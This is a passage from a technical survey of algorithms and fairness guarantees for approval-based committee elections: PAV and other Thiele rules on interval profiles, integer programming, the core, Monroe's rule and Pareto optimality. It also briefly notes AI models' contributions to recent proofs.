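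VEI profiles are much easier. If two candidates' supporters start from the same end of the voter order, one candidate has all of the other's supporters. So some best committee consists of the p most popular candidates from the left end and the k − p most popular from the right end, and we can find it by trying every p from 0 to k.

Elkind and Lackner conjectured that PAV remains NP-hard on both CI and VI profiles. Peters thought that they based this largely on the difficulty of making step-by-step methods work, and found a polynomial-time algorithm for CI by another route. The VI case stayed open until 2026. (Strictly, a fast algorithm refutes the conjecture only if some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, as almost everyone believes.)

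### The integer program

Peters wrote the election as an *integer program*, a list of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. The variable x_c is 1 if candidate c wins a seat and 0 if not. The variable z_{v,j} is 1 if the program counts a j-th approved winner for voter v. The program maximises the sum of w_j × z_{v,j} over all voters v and all j from 1 to k, subject to these conditions:

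- The x_c add up to k.
- For each voter v, the sum of z_{v,1} to z_{v,k} is at most the sum of x_c over the candidates she approves.
- Every variable is 0 or 1.

If a voter approves two of the winners, two of her z variables can equal 1. Setting z_{v,1} and z_{v,2} to 1 is the best choice because no later weight is larger, so the total equals the Thiele score. With 100 voters, 10 candidates and 3 seats, there are 310 variables.

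Solving integer programs is NP-hard in general. If we let the variables take any value from 0 to 1, we get a *linear program*, which we can solve in polynomial time, but its best solution may assign fractions of seats. Suppose six voters cast the ballots {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c}, {d,e}, {d,f} and {e,f}, and there are three seats. Giving half a seat to each candidate gives every voter a total of 1, for a Chamberlin-Courant score of 6. No real committee scores more than 5, because satisfying all of the first three voters takes two winners, and so does satisfying all of the last three.

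*Total unimodularity* is a property of the matrix of conditions that rules out fractional seats. It requires every square submatrix, formed by deleting rows and columns, to have determinant −1, 0 or 1. The solutions that a linear program allows form a solid with flat sides, and some corner of the solid always achieves the highest score. Each corner solves a system with as many equations as unknowns, and Cramer's rule gives each unknown as one determinant divided by the determinant of the system. If the numbers on the right-hand sides are whole, the first determinant is whole, and dividing by 1 or −1 keeps it whole. The triangle matrix 110 / 101 / 011 has determinant −2, and dividing by it produces the half seats.

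A matrix in which every row has its 1s together is totally unimodular. To prove this, take any square submatrix, whose rows also have their 1s together, and subtract from each column the column to its right. This does not change the determinant. A row whose 1s ran from column s to column t now has a 1 in column t, a −1 in column s − 1 if there is such a column, and 0s elsewhere. There are three cases:

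- If some row contains only 0s, the determinant is 0.
- If some row has a single nonzero entry, we can delete that row and the entry's column. This changes the sign of the determinant at most, and we continue with the smaller matrix.
- If every row has both a 1 and a −1, the columns add up to zero, so the determinant is 0.

On a CI profile, the approval matrix has this form once we order the candidates along the axis. The condition that the x_c add up to k adds a row of 1s, which fits any axis. Each z variable appears in only one of the sums, with coefficient 1 or −1, so the deletion step also removes the columns for these variables. The whole matrix is therefore totally unimodular, and the linear program has a whole-number optimum for every Thiele rule.

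The user does not need to find the axis or even know that one exists. Standard software for integer programs starts by solving the linear program. It can stop there on a CI profile, and on any other profile it continues searching and still returns a correct committee.

### Why voter interval profiles are different

The approval matrix of a VI profile, which has unbroken columns instead of rows, is also totally unimodular, because swapping rows and columns does not change a determinant. But adding the row of 1s can destroy the property. The ballots {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d} satisfy VI, and with the extra row at the top they give

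| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting columns b, c and d from column a changes column a to −2, 0, 0, 0, so the determinant is −2. Lassota and Sornat show that the determinant can be as far from zero as we like. With 2r candidates and 2r − 1 voters who each approve a and one other candidate that no other voter approves, it is 2 − 2r.

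Fractional corners occur. If there are two seats and each voter's total must be exactly 1, the only solution of the four equations gives each candidate half a seat. This shows that Peters's argument fails, but not that the problem is hard. For ten years nobody knew whether a fast method existed.

### A price for each seat

Manurangsi and Sornat answered the question in April 2026, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*. They drop the limit on the number of winners, which removes the row of 1s, and instead subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each winner. Without that row, the matrix is totally unimodular on VI profiles, so the linear program has a whole-number optimal solution for any penalty. Higher penalties produce smaller committees, so we can look for the penalty that produces k winners.

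This method could fail if no price makes a committee of size k the best choice. Consider six voters with the ballots {a,b}, {b}, {a,c}, {c}, {a,d} and {d}. Under Chamberlin-Courant, the best score is 3 with one seat, 4 with two and 6 with three. Two seats beat one only if the price per seat is below 1, and they beat three only if it is above 2, so the method can never find the best pair. This profile is not VI. The three supporters of a would have to be consecutive, but then the middle one could not be next to the voter who shares her other candidate, as VI also requires.

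Manurangsi and Sornat prove that on VI profiles, each additional seat raises the best score by no more than the previous one did; that is, the best score is a concave function of committee size. Their proof takes any two committees and builds one of a size in between whose score is at least as high as linear interpolation between the two scores.

For example, in the profile {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, the voters who approve each candidate form an interval: voters 1 to 3 approve a, while only voters 1, 2 and 3 respectively approve b, c and d. We want to combine the committees {a} and {b,c,d} into a committee of two.

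1. Put the four intervals together and sort their left ends, which are 1, 1, 2, 3, and separately their right ends, which are 1, 2, 3, 3.
2. Pair the two lists in order. This gives the intervals 1–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–3. Each voter is in two of them, as she was in two of the original ones.
3. Deal the new intervals alternately into two halves, {1–1, 2–3} and {1–2, 3–3}.
4. Turn one of the halves back into real candidates.

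Because of this pairing, both ends move to the right along the list, so the intervals that contain any given voter are consecutive. If we deal the intervals alternately into two halves, the numbers that contain her in each half differ by at most one. Since the weights never increase, splitting a voter's winners as evenly as possible between two committees gives the highest total score. The two halves therefore score at least as much in total as the two original committees, and at least one half scores at least the original committees' average. Here, under PAV, each half scores 3, as did each original committee.

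The intervals 1–2 and 2–3 are not candidates, but exchanging their right ends turns them into 1–3 and 2–2, which are a and c. In general, such an exchange replaces two overlapping intervals with their union and their intersection. Our half gets as many of the new intervals as it had of the old ones. If it had exactly one, it gets the longer new interval, which covers everyone the old one did. The half {1–2, 3–3} becomes {a,d}, with a PAV score of 3.5. Larger profiles need more exchanges, but no exchange can lower the score.

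With this result, the search over per-seat penalties always works. On the same profile, the best PAV scores for one to four seats are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The program elects only a at any penalty between 0.5 and 3, and all four candidates at any penalty below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all four sizes are equally good. To elect two winners, the algorithm takes the committees {a} and {a,b,c,d}. It keeps a, who is on both, and assigns the remaining intervals alternately to two groups, {c} and {b,d}. Adding a to {c} gives {a,c}, which has the best possible score for two seats, 3.5.

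The price range does not need to be searched very finely, because the best size changes only at prices equal to differences between best scores. With 100 voters and 10 candidates, these prices are multiples of 1/2520 under PAV, so about 19 halvings of the range from 0 to 100 are enough.

Google's AI model Gemini produced the idea of charging for seats and the main part of the concavity proof. Manurangsi and Sornat first asked Gemini Pro to prove that the problem was NP-hard. It instead proposed a polynomial-time algorithm based on network flow, which was wrong because it could elect more than k candidates. When they pointed this out, it proposed charging for seats, but its proof of concavity was incorrect, and several further attempts did not repair it. They then restated concavity as a self-contained problem about intervals, and Gemini Deep Think proved it in its first response.

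That version covered only two committees whose sizes differ by two. It also left a gap, because a candidate on both committees could be elected twice. Manurangsi and Sornat closed the gap by setting the shared candidates aside, and extended the result to committees of any two sizes.

### Moving seats to dominating candidates

In May 2026, Avramidis and colleagues independently solved the problem with a method that also covers VCI and LC profiles. They keep Peters's program, including the row of 1s, and prove that it always has a whole-number optimum on these profiles, even though some corners of its feasible region are fractional.

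Their method relies on *dominated* candidates. Candidate a dominates candidate b if everyone who approves b also approves a, and a has at least one other supporter. If b holds part of a seat and a holds less than a full one, moving some of b's share to a lowers no voter's total. Likewise, replacing an elected b with an unelected a lowers no voter's total. Lassota and Sornat prove that under any Thiele rule, at least one best committee has no member dominated by an unelected candidate. If the weights are strictly decreasing, every best committee has this property.

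We cannot simply delete the dominated candidates at the start. In the profile {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, candidate a dominates the other three, but with two seats we have to elect one of them too. The algorithm therefore works on the solution of the linear program:

1. Solve the linear program.
2. As long as a candidate with part of a seat has a dominating candidate without a full seat, move as much of the share as possible to the dominating one.
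3. Elect everyone who now has a full seat and drop everyone who has none.
4. Solve the program again for the candidates who still have fractions and the seats that remain. Each voter's weights continue from the number of winners she already has.

With two seats under Chamberlin-Courant, the solver may return half a seat for each candidate in this profile, because every voter then has a total of 1 and the score reaches its maximum of 3. Moving b's half to a leaves a with a full seat and b with none. Candidates c and d still have half a seat each, and neither dominates the other, so step 4 chooses between them for the last seat. Every voter already approves a, so both choices are equally good, and the result is {a,c} or {a,d}.

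Step 4 gives a whole-number answer because an LC profile without dominated candidates is always CI. Take the LC order of voters and candidates, and suppose voter i approves a and c but not b, who is between them. Let j be any voter who approves b. If i came before j, the LC rule applied to b and c would force i to approve b, so j must come before i. Applying the rule to a and b then forces j to approve a. Every voter who approves b therefore also approves a, and i approves a but not b, so a dominates b. If no candidate is dominated, every ballot must therefore be an interval. Total unimodularity then applies to the remaining program, as Peters showed.

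The order of the moves in step 2 affects the running time. Avramidis and colleagues always choose the pair in which the dominating candidate has the most additional supporters, which keeps the number of moves polynomial.

Under PAV, the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, so only the first step is needed. Moving a share to a dominating candidate would strictly increase the score, so an optimal solution allows no such move. Avramidis and colleagues prove that every optimal corner of the program is a whole-number solution. Peters's unmodified program was therefore already giving correct PAV committees on VI profiles while the question was still open.

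The theorem also implies that the best score is concave in the committee size on every LC profile, not only on VI profiles. Averaging a best committee of size k − 1 and a best committee of size k + 1 gives a fractional solution with k seats that scores at least the average of their scores. Since the program has a whole-number optimum, some committee of size k scores at least as high as this fractional solution.

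### Where the method stops

The argument does not extend from LC to PSC. The triangle profile is PSC and has no dominated candidates, but it fits no axis. With two copies of it, as in the example with half seats, the linear program's optimal score is higher than any committee can reach.

Manurangsi and Sornat report that in 2020 Peters and Martin Lackner extended the CI result to profiles where the candidates can be arranged in a circle so that each voter approves an unbroken arc. This condition allows more profiles than CI does. The single triangle satisfies it, for example, because any two of three candidates on a circle are neighbours.

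Avramidis and colleagues also studied profiles that fit on a tree instead of a line. Each voter and each candidate gets a connected part of the tree, and a voter approves the candidates whose parts intersect hers. VCI is the special case in which the tree is a single path. Finding a winning committee is NP-hard on tree profiles, even under Chamberlin-Courant and even when every candidate occupies a single point.

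Requiring ballots to fit a tree does not restrict them, because every approval profile fits a star, which is a tree with a centre and one branch for each candidate. Each candidate sits at the tip of her branch, and each voter is assigned the centre and the tips of the candidates she approves. Each voter's part of the tree is then connected and contains no other candidates.

The condition becomes restrictive if every point of the tree must hold a candidate. The centre of the star then has a candidate, and anyone who approves two candidates on different branches must also approve that candidate. The problem is still NP-hard. Avramidis and colleagues prove this by adding voters who each approve only one candidate, at a tip of the star, so that giving the central candidate a seat loses more support than it gains.

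Lassota and Sornat prove that every Thiele rule has a polynomial-time algorithm when each candidate has at most two supporters, even if the ballots don't fit on a line or meet any other condition. With three supporters per candidate, finding a winning committee is NP-hard for PAV.

If every candidate has exactly two supporters, any k winners receive exactly 2k approvals in total. The proof therefore replaces the integer program's condition that the x_c add up to k with the condition that the z variables add up to 2k. Each variable then appears in exactly two conditions, with coefficient 1 or −1. Programs of this type generalise the problem of matching people into pairs and can be solved in polynomial time, even though their matrices need not be totally unimodular. The proof gives candidates with only one supporter a second, imaginary one, whose approvals do not count towards the score.

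Lassota and Sornat also found an algorithm that works on any profile and is fast when the winning score is small. Its running time is linear in the number of voters but grows very quickly with the score. Before the polynomial-time solutions for VI profiles appeared, they made partial progress with a third algorithm, which groups the candidates by their last supporter in the voter order. Within a group, the candidates' sets of supporters are nested, so a best committee takes the most popular candidates first, and the algorithm only has to decide how many to take from each group. They asked whether this approach extends to VCI profiles, for which the algorithm of Avramidis and colleagues now runs in polynomial time.

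It is unknown whether a purely combinatorial algorithm, one that does not solve a linear program, exists for CI or VI profiles in general. Avramidis and colleagues also ask exactly which conditions on ballots make Thiele rules easy to compute.

### Minimax approval voting and Monroe's rule

Two other well-known rules also become easier to compute on a line, though they are not Thiele rules. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and Remzi Sanver proposed one of them, *minimax approval voting*, in 2007. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates in exactly one of them. The rule elects a committee whose distance from the least satisfied voter's ballot, which is the largest distance from any ballot, is as small as possible.

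In the staircase profile, with ballots {a,b}, {b,c}, {b,c,d} and {d,e}, the committee {b,d} is at distances 2, 2, 1 and 2. The committee {b,c} is at distance 4 from the last ballot, with which it shares no candidates, so minimax ranks {b,d} above {b,c}. The rule depends only on the largest distance, not on how many voters are that far from the committee. In the example with 100 voters, all ten possible committees tie because each has a largest distance of 4.

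Finding a winning committee under this rule is also NP-hard in general. Elkind and Lackner gave polynomial-time algorithms for VEI, CEI, weakly single-crossing and partition profiles, but left CI and VI open. Lassota and Sornat report that a polynomial-time algorithm for VI has since appeared.

The 2026 work on Thiele rules gives a method for finding a minimax committee on any LC profile, because the algorithm of Avramidis and colleagues still works when each voter has her own weights. If a voter approves s candidates, j of whom are on a committee of size k, her distance from the committee is k + s − 2j. This is at most t when j is at least (k + s − t)/2. Let q be that number rounded up, or 0 if it is negative. If some voter's q is larger than k, t is too small. Otherwise, each voter gets a weight of 1 for each of her first q approved winners and 0 for any others. A committee's score then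 equals the sum of all the q values exactly when every voter is within distance t. We try t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until some committee reaches that score, and that committee is minimax.

In the staircase profile with two seats, t = 1 would require two winners from each of the ballots {a,b} and {d,e}, or four in total. With t = 2, the voter who approves {b,c,d} needs two approved winners and every other voter needs one. The committee {b,d} meets these requirements.

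*Monroe's rule*, proposed by Burt Monroe in 1995, assigns every voter to one committee member, and each member must represent the same number of voters, up to rounding. With approval ballots, it elects the committee that leaves the fewest voters with a representative they do not approve. Chamberlin and Courant's original proposal allowed groups of very different sizes and compensated by giving representatives of larger groups more votes in the assembly, whereas Monroe insisted on one vote per member.

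Monroe's rule divides the 100 voters into groups of 33, 33 and 34, one for each committee member. With {a,b,d}, 33 of the 66 voters who approve a and b are assigned to a and 33 to b, and only the voter who wants e gets a representative she does not approve. Chamberlin-Courant elects {a,d,e}, but under Monroe's rule at most 34 of those 66 voters can be assigned to a, so at least 32 get a representative they do not approve.

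The rule is NP-hard for arbitrary ballots. *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2014) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for ballots that satisfy CI. Each ballot is an interval of the axis, and each winner is a point that can represent a limited number of voters. The algorithm chooses k points to maximize the number of voters assigned to a point in their own interval. Ignoring constant factors, its running time is bounded by n³m³k³, or 27 billion steps for 100 voters, 10 candidates and 3 seats. Lassota and Sornat report that the rule is also easy to compute on VI profiles.

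Betzler and colleagues prove that Monroe's rule is NP-hard even for single-peaked preferences when voters use arbitrary whole numbers to rate how badly each candidate would represent them, rather than just approving or disapproving. Chamberlin and Courant's rule has a polynomial-time algorithm in the same setting, so the difficulty comes from Monroe's requirement that groups be of equal size.

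## Fair representation on a line

The *core* is a demanding standard of fairness for committees, which Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and colleagues introduced for approval ballots in 2017. When n voters fill k seats, any group S of voters may propose up to k|S|/n candidates, its proportional share of the seats. The group has a valid objection to a committee if some set of candidates within that limit gives every voter in the group more approved candidates than the committee does. A committee is in the core if no group has a valid objection to it.

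In the example with 100 voters and three seats, the 66 voters who approve a, b and c have a share of 1.98 seats, so they may propose one candidate. The 33 who approve only d have a share of 0.99, so they may not propose anyone. The committees {a,b,c}, {a,b,d} and {a,d,e} are all in the core. If the voter who approves e stays home, the shares rise to exactly two seats and one seat. The 33 voters can then object to {a,b,c} by proposing d, and the 66 can object to {a,d,e} by proposing a and b. Of the three committees, only {a,b,d} is still in the core.

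Pierczyński and Skowron note that the core implies several weaker standards, including *extended justified representation* (EJR). EJR requires that if at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of these voters approves at least ℓ winners. The core is stricter because a group can object even if its members approve different candidates among those they propose.

### Standard rules can fail even on an axis

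PAV, whose weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, satisfies EJR but can elect a committee outside the core.

| | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a and b1 to b6 |
| Voter 2 | b1 to b6 and c |
| Voter 3 | d1 to d6 |

PAV elects the six b's and the six d's, with a score of 3 × 2.45 = 7.35. Replacing one d with candidate a would lower the score, since it would add 1/7 for voter 1 and take 1/6 from voter 3. But voters 1 and 2 may propose 12 × 2/3 = 8 candidates. If they propose a, c and the six b's, each of them gets seven approved candidates instead of six, so they have a valid objection.

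Under PAV, all three voters look equally well off because each has six approved winners. But voters 1 and 2 share their six, while voter 3, a third of the electorate, has half the seats to herself. The ballots satisfy CI and VI, and even DUE, so fitting on a line does not prevent this imbalance.

This example enlarges one by Pierczyński and Skowron, which has four b's, four d's and eight seats. There the proposal has six candidates, but two of three voters may propose at most five, so the objection is not valid. With s b's, s d's and 2s seats, the proposal has s + 2 candidates and the limit is 4s/3, so the objection is valid only if s is at least 6.

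The *method of equal shares* (Rule X) also satisfies EJR. Each voter starts with one dollar, and a candidate's supporters must jointly pay n/k dollars for a seat. At each step, the rule elects the candidate whose supporters can cover the cost with the lowest maximum payment per voter. Pierczyński and Skowron give an example with 42 voters and 14 seats, so each seat costs three dollars.

| Number of voters | Approved candidates |
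|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2, c1 to c3 |
| 8 | x1, x2, c1 to c3, a1 to a4 |
| 12 | c1 to c3, a1 to a4, e1, e2, b1 to b4 |
| 12 | a1 to a4, e1, e2, b1 to b4, d1 to d3 |
| 8 | b1 to b4, d1 to d3, y1, y2 |
| 1 | d1 to d3, y1, y2 |

The rule first elects the a's and b's, who have 32 supporters each. It then elects the two e's, which uses up the money of the 24 voters in the middle. The nine voters in the top two rows can afford two more candidates, and they approve both the x's and the c's. If the rule picks the two x's, and the two y's at the other end, the committee is not in the core, because replacing the e's, x's and y's with the c's and d's also fills 14 seats and gives every voter one more approved winner.

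This failure depends on a tie, because at that point a c costs the nine voters the same as an x. If the rule picked two c's and two d's instead, the 24 voters in the middle would each have 12 approved winners, compared with 11 under the alternative committee.

### An algorithm for LC profiles

Pierczyński and Skowron proved that every LC profile has a committee in the core and that a simple algorithm finds one in polynomial time. A profile is LC if its voters and candidates can be ordered so that no 0 in the approval matrix has both a 1 to its right and a 1 below it. All CI and VI profiles are LC. The algorithm needs n/k to be a whole number. If it isn't, we can replace every voter with k identical copies, because any objection to a committee in the original election is also valid in the enlarged one.

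1. Go through the voters in order. Each voter gives k/n of a seat to the first candidate in the candidate order whom she approves and who does not yet have a full seat. If there is no such candidate, she gives nothing.
2. Elect every candidate with a full seat, and set aside the n/k voters who contributed to each one.
3. Line up the remaining voters who gave a share, in the same order. Take the first of them and every (n/k)th voter after that, and elect the candidates to whom they gave their shares.
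4. Fill any empty seats with any candidates.

In the staircase profile with two seats, n/k is 2, so each voter gives half a seat.

| Voter | Ballot | Gives half a seat to | That candidate's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a,b} | a | 1/2 |
| 2 | {b,c} | b | 1/2 |
| 3 | {b,c,d} | b | 1 |
| 4 | {d,e} | d | 1/2 |

Candidate b has a full seat, so we elect b and set aside voters 2 and 3. Voters 1 and 4 remain, and we elect a because voter 1, the first of them, gave her share to a. Voter 4 approves neither member of the committee {a,b}, but one voter out of four is too few to propose a candidate, and nobody else would gain by joining her. If we reverse both orders, the shares go to e, d, c and b, and nobody has a full seat. We then elect e and c, who got the shares of the first and third voters in line. The committees {a,b}, {c,e} and {b,d} are all in the core, and {b,d} gives every voter a winner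 she approves.

The algorithm also corrects PAV's mistake in the election with 12 seats. Four copies of each voter are enough to make n/k equal to 1, so each copy fills one seat. Voter 1's copies elect a, b1, b2 and b3, voter 2's elect b4, b5, b6 and c, and voter 3's elect d1 to d4. Voters 1 and 2 each approve seven winners, and voter 3 approves four, which is her proportional share.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no group can object to the shares themselves. Suppose every member of a group S would have more approved seats under a proposal T than under the shares. We go through S from the last voter to the first, and for each voter we remove k/n of a seat in T from the candidate to whom she gave her share. If T contains none of that candidate, we first move k/n of a seat to that candidate from a later one in T whom she approves. Under the LC rule, any earlier voter who approves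 the later candidate also approves the earlier one, so the move harms no earlier voter.

Each removal lowers T and the shares by the same amount, so the remaining members of S still prefer what is left of T. T started with at most k|S|/n seats, so when only one member of S remains, at most k/n of a seat is left in T. That is no more than she already has from her own share, which contradicts her preferring what is left of T.

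The second part shows that after steps 2 and 3, every voter approves at least as many winners as her total of approved shares, rounded down. The LC rule ensures that the choices of successive voters in step 3 move in one direction along the candidate order, and that the voters whose choices a given person approves are consecutive. If there are q such voters, at least q × k/n of them, rounded down, are among the evenly spaced voters. The evenly spaced voters elect different candidates, because if two of them chose the same candidate, more than n/k voters would support that candidate, who would already have a full seat. A group that objects to the committee must offer each member at least one more approved winner than she has, which is more than her total of approved shares. The group could therefore also object to the shares, which the first part rules out.

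The 2021 text differs in one detail. If all the candidates a voter approves have full seats, she gives her share to the first candidate in the order without a full seat, even though she does not approve that candidate. This can elect too few people. Suppose nine voters fill three seats and cast the ballots {a}, {a}, {a}, {a,g}, {a}, {a}, {a,g}, {h} and {h}, and a candidate f, whom nobody approves, stands between a and g. After a has a full seat, the remaining shares go to g, f, f, g, h and h, and the two evenly spaced voters both choose g. The proof works if voters whose approved candidates all have full seats give nothing, as in step 1.

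### The core is never empty

For nine years nobody knew whether every approval election has a committee in the core. Peters proved in 2025 that it does when there are at most eight seats, because at least one winning PAV committee is then in the core. PAV has only one winning committee in the example with eight seats, so that committee is in the core and the example cannot work. A few months before the general answer, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that a core committee exists when voters cast at most seven different ballots.

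In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that the core is never empty for approval ballots and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds a committee in it. A core committee therefore exists whether or not the ballots fit on a line.

Their proof uses payments. Each voter has one unit of money, which she divides between the winners she approves and a reserve that she keeps. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

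- No voter pays any winner more than she keeps in reserve.
- No winner receives more than n/k in total.
- The supporters of any unelected candidate together hold less than n/k in reserve.

To see why, suppose a group S objects to the committee and proposes T. Suppose also that each member pays her old amount to every winner in T, and her full reserve to every new candidate in T whom she approves. She approves more candidates in T than in the committee, so the new candidates she approves outnumber the approved winners missing from T. Since her reserve is at least as large as any of her payments, she pays at least her whole unit, and the group pays at least |S|. But every candidate in T receives at most n/k, and the new ones receive less, so the total is below |T| × n/k. The group is therefore too small to propose T.

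In the election with 12 seats, n/k is 1/4. Under PAV's committee, voters 1 and 2 each have six approved winners. If they divide their money equally, they pay 1/7 to each winner and keep 1/7, so each b receives 2/7, more than the allowed 1/4. Under the committee from the LC algorithm, they can pay 1/8 to each of seven winners and keep 1/8, so each b receives exactly 1/4. Voter 3 pays 1/5 to each of four d's and keeps 1/5, less than the 1/4 needed for a fifth d. These payments prove that the committee is in the core. Checking directly whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete, but a linear program can find suitable payments or determine that none exist. Payments are a slightly stricter test because they also rule out objections in which voters and candidates take part only fractionally.

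To prove that such a committee exists, Becker and colleagues define a score, *harmonic entropy*, that depends on both the committee and the payments. It is higher when voters spread their money more evenly, and it equals the PAV score when every voter divides her money equally. They maximise it over all payments that meet the first two conditions. If the third condition fails for some unelected candidate, adding that candidate raises the score by at least n/k. One of the k + 1 winners can then be removed, which lowers the score by at most n/(k+1). This is less than n/k, so the swap raises the score overall. The third condition must therefore hold when the score is at its maximum.

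Finding the highest-scoring committee is NP-hard, but the argument works for any committee whose score no single swap improves by much. An algorithm can start from any committee and swap candidates until it reaches one of these, which takes a polynomial number of swaps.

The proof checker Lean has verified the existence theorem. Becker and colleagues write that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in "a lengthy interactive session". They had been looking for a committee only approximately in the core. The model first improved the approximation to a factor of about 2.065 and, after repeated prompts, found the entropy-based approach. The researchers suggested aiming for the stricter version with fractional objections, verified the argument, and rewrote the proofs.

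Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* originally posed the problem as a search for a counterexample. The theorem shows that none exists, and Epoch AI now marks the problem as solved by "human + AI". Peters told Epoch AI that he doubts the team would have found the proof without the model, but that the model does not appear able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

### What an axis still adds

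An axis makes a core committee much easier to find. For the small election with 12 seats, the general algorithm could need 968 swaps in the worst case, with up to 25 linear programs to solve before each swap and on the order of 100,000 variables in each program. Real runs may need far less. The LC algorithm needs only one pass through 12 copies of the voters, which can be done by hand.

The axis also matters for rankings, which the 2026 theorem does not cover. With full rankings, a voter compares two committees by the highest-ranked candidate who is on only one of them. Under this definition, the core can be empty, but Pierczyński and Skowron proved that it is never empty for single-peaked or single-crossing rankings. They also proved that a version of the same algorithm finds a committee in the core for these rankings.

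Well-known rules for rankings fail this test even when voters and candidates are points on a line. Suppose four voters fill two seats and rank the candidates b a c d e, c b d a e, c d b e a and d e c b a. Monroe's rule elects {b,d}. The second and third voters are half of the electorate, so they may propose one candidate, and both rank c first. The algorithm gives c a full seat from these two voters and elects {b,c}.

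A condition looser than single-peaked or single-crossing does not guarantee a core committee. In an example by Pierczyński and Skowron, 600 voters fill seven seats. Half rank g first and half rank h first, so any committee in the core must include both. The other candidates form six blocks of 100. The voters who rank g first rank blocks A, B and C above the other three. A hundred of them order these blocks A, B, C, another hundred B, C, A, and the last hundred C, A, B. Within each hundred, no two voters start a block at the same candidate, and each voter ranks the rest of the block in cyclic order. Blocks D, E and F play the same role for the voters who rank h first.

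With five seats left, one half of the electorate has at most two winners from its three blocks. Suppose this half ranks g first. If both winners are in A, 200 voters rank every candidate in C above both winners and prefer g with a member of C. If one winner is in A and one in B, 200 voters rank A above B, and 198 of these prefer the candidate just before the winner in A's circle. Two seats require only 172 voters, so the group has a valid objection in both cases. The same argument works if these blocks have fewer winners.

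An axis also makes it possible to choose fairly by lottery. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) gives a method that starts from shares of seats to which no group can object and lays them end to end along a CI axis. The method picks a random point in the first unit of length, then elects the candidates whose shares contain that point or any point a whole number of units after it. Each candidate's chance of winning equals her share. The number of winners in any stretch of the axis is the total share of that stretch, rounded up or down. Every voter therefore approves at least as many winners as the total share of her approved candidates, rounded down, and every committee the lottery can produce is in the core.

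In the staircase profile, the shares are 1/2 for a, 1 for b and 1/2 for d, so the lottery elects {a,b} or {b,d} with equal probability. Becker and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary ballots, any fractional committee can be rounded in this way when there are at most five voters, but that this no longer holds for larger elections.

### Pareto optimality

A committee is *Pareto optimal* if no other committee of the same size gives every voter at least as many approved winners and some voter more. In the staircase profile, {c,e} is in the core but is not Pareto optimal, because {b,d} gives voters 1 and 3 one more approved winner each and no voter fewer.

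Checking whether a committee is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete in general, because a better committee may differ from it in several members at once. For example, suppose five voters approve {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c}, {b,d} and {c}. The committee {a,b} gives the first four voters one approved winner each, while {c,d} gives all five voters one each. But neither a nor b is dominated by c or d, because a and b each have one supporter who rejects c and another who rejects d. The improvement therefore requires replacing both members together.

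*Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* proves that on CI or VI profiles, a committee is Pareto optimal exactly when no unelected candidate dominates a member. The first four ballots in the example form a ring, which both conditions exclude. On a CI axis, no single outsider satisfies all the supporters of a non-dominated member, so making up for her loss requires outsiders on both sides of her. Neighbouring members can share these replacements, but the replacements still outnumber the members they replace.

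This result makes Pareto optimality easy to check and easy to combine with other goals. If we add the unelected candidate with the most approvals to any Pareto optimal committee, the new committee is also Pareto optimal. We can also turn any Pareto optimal committee into any other of the same size by swapping one candidate at a time, using only candidates from the two committees and keeping every intermediate committee Pareto optimal.

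The same work gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Pareto optimal committee that satisfies *EJR+*, a stronger form of EJR. EJR+ requires that whenever at least ℓn/k voters approve the same unelected candidate, at least one of them approves ℓ or more winners. While the committee fails this condition for some unelected candidates, the algorithm elects the one with the most approvals. It then fills any empty seats with the most approved remaining candidates. PAV committees are also Pareto optimal and satisfy EJR+, so the 2026 algorithms for computing PAV on VI profiles also find such committees.

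For arbitrary ballots, *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to find a committee that is Pareto optimal and satisfies *justified representation*. This property only requires that in every group of n/k voters who approve a common candidate, at least one member approves a winner. Every committee in the core satisfies it, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a committee that is both in the core and Pareto optimal.

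On a CI or VI profile, we can find a committee that is both in the core and Pareto optimal. We start with a committee in the core and, as long as an unelected candidate dominates a member, replace the member with that candidate. No voter ends up with fewer approved winners, so no new objection can arise. Each replacement raises the total number of approvals, so the process stops after at most nk steps, and the committee is then Pareto optimal. In the staircase profile, b dominates c and d dominates e, so {c,e} becomes {b,d}. The general existence theorem does not provide this benefit of the axis.

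### Representing every member of a group

Under the core and EJR, a group has no complaint as long as one of its members has enough approved winners, even if the other members have none. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Brill, Israel and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that applies to each voter. A voter is entitled to f seats if f is the largest number for which she belongs to a group of at least f × n/k voters who all approve the same f candidates. A committee provides *individual representation* if every voter has at least as many approved winners as she is entitled to.

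Such a committee does not always exist, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. CI does not guarantee one. Suppose 12 voters fill three seats. One voter approves {a,b}, one {c,d}, one {e,f} and one {g,h}, and the other eight approve all eight candidates. The first voter and those eight all approve a and b, and two seats require only eight voters, so she is entitled to two seats. The same is true of the {c,d}, {e,f} and {g,h} voters. But each candidate is approved by only one of these four voters, so any three winners leave at least one of the four with no approved winner.

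The gap grows with committee size. For any k, there is a CI profile in which every committee of size k leaves some voter who is entitled to k − 1 seats with no approved winner. This is the worst possible shortfall, because a voter is entitled to all k seats only when all voters approve k candidates in common, and we can then elect those candidates.

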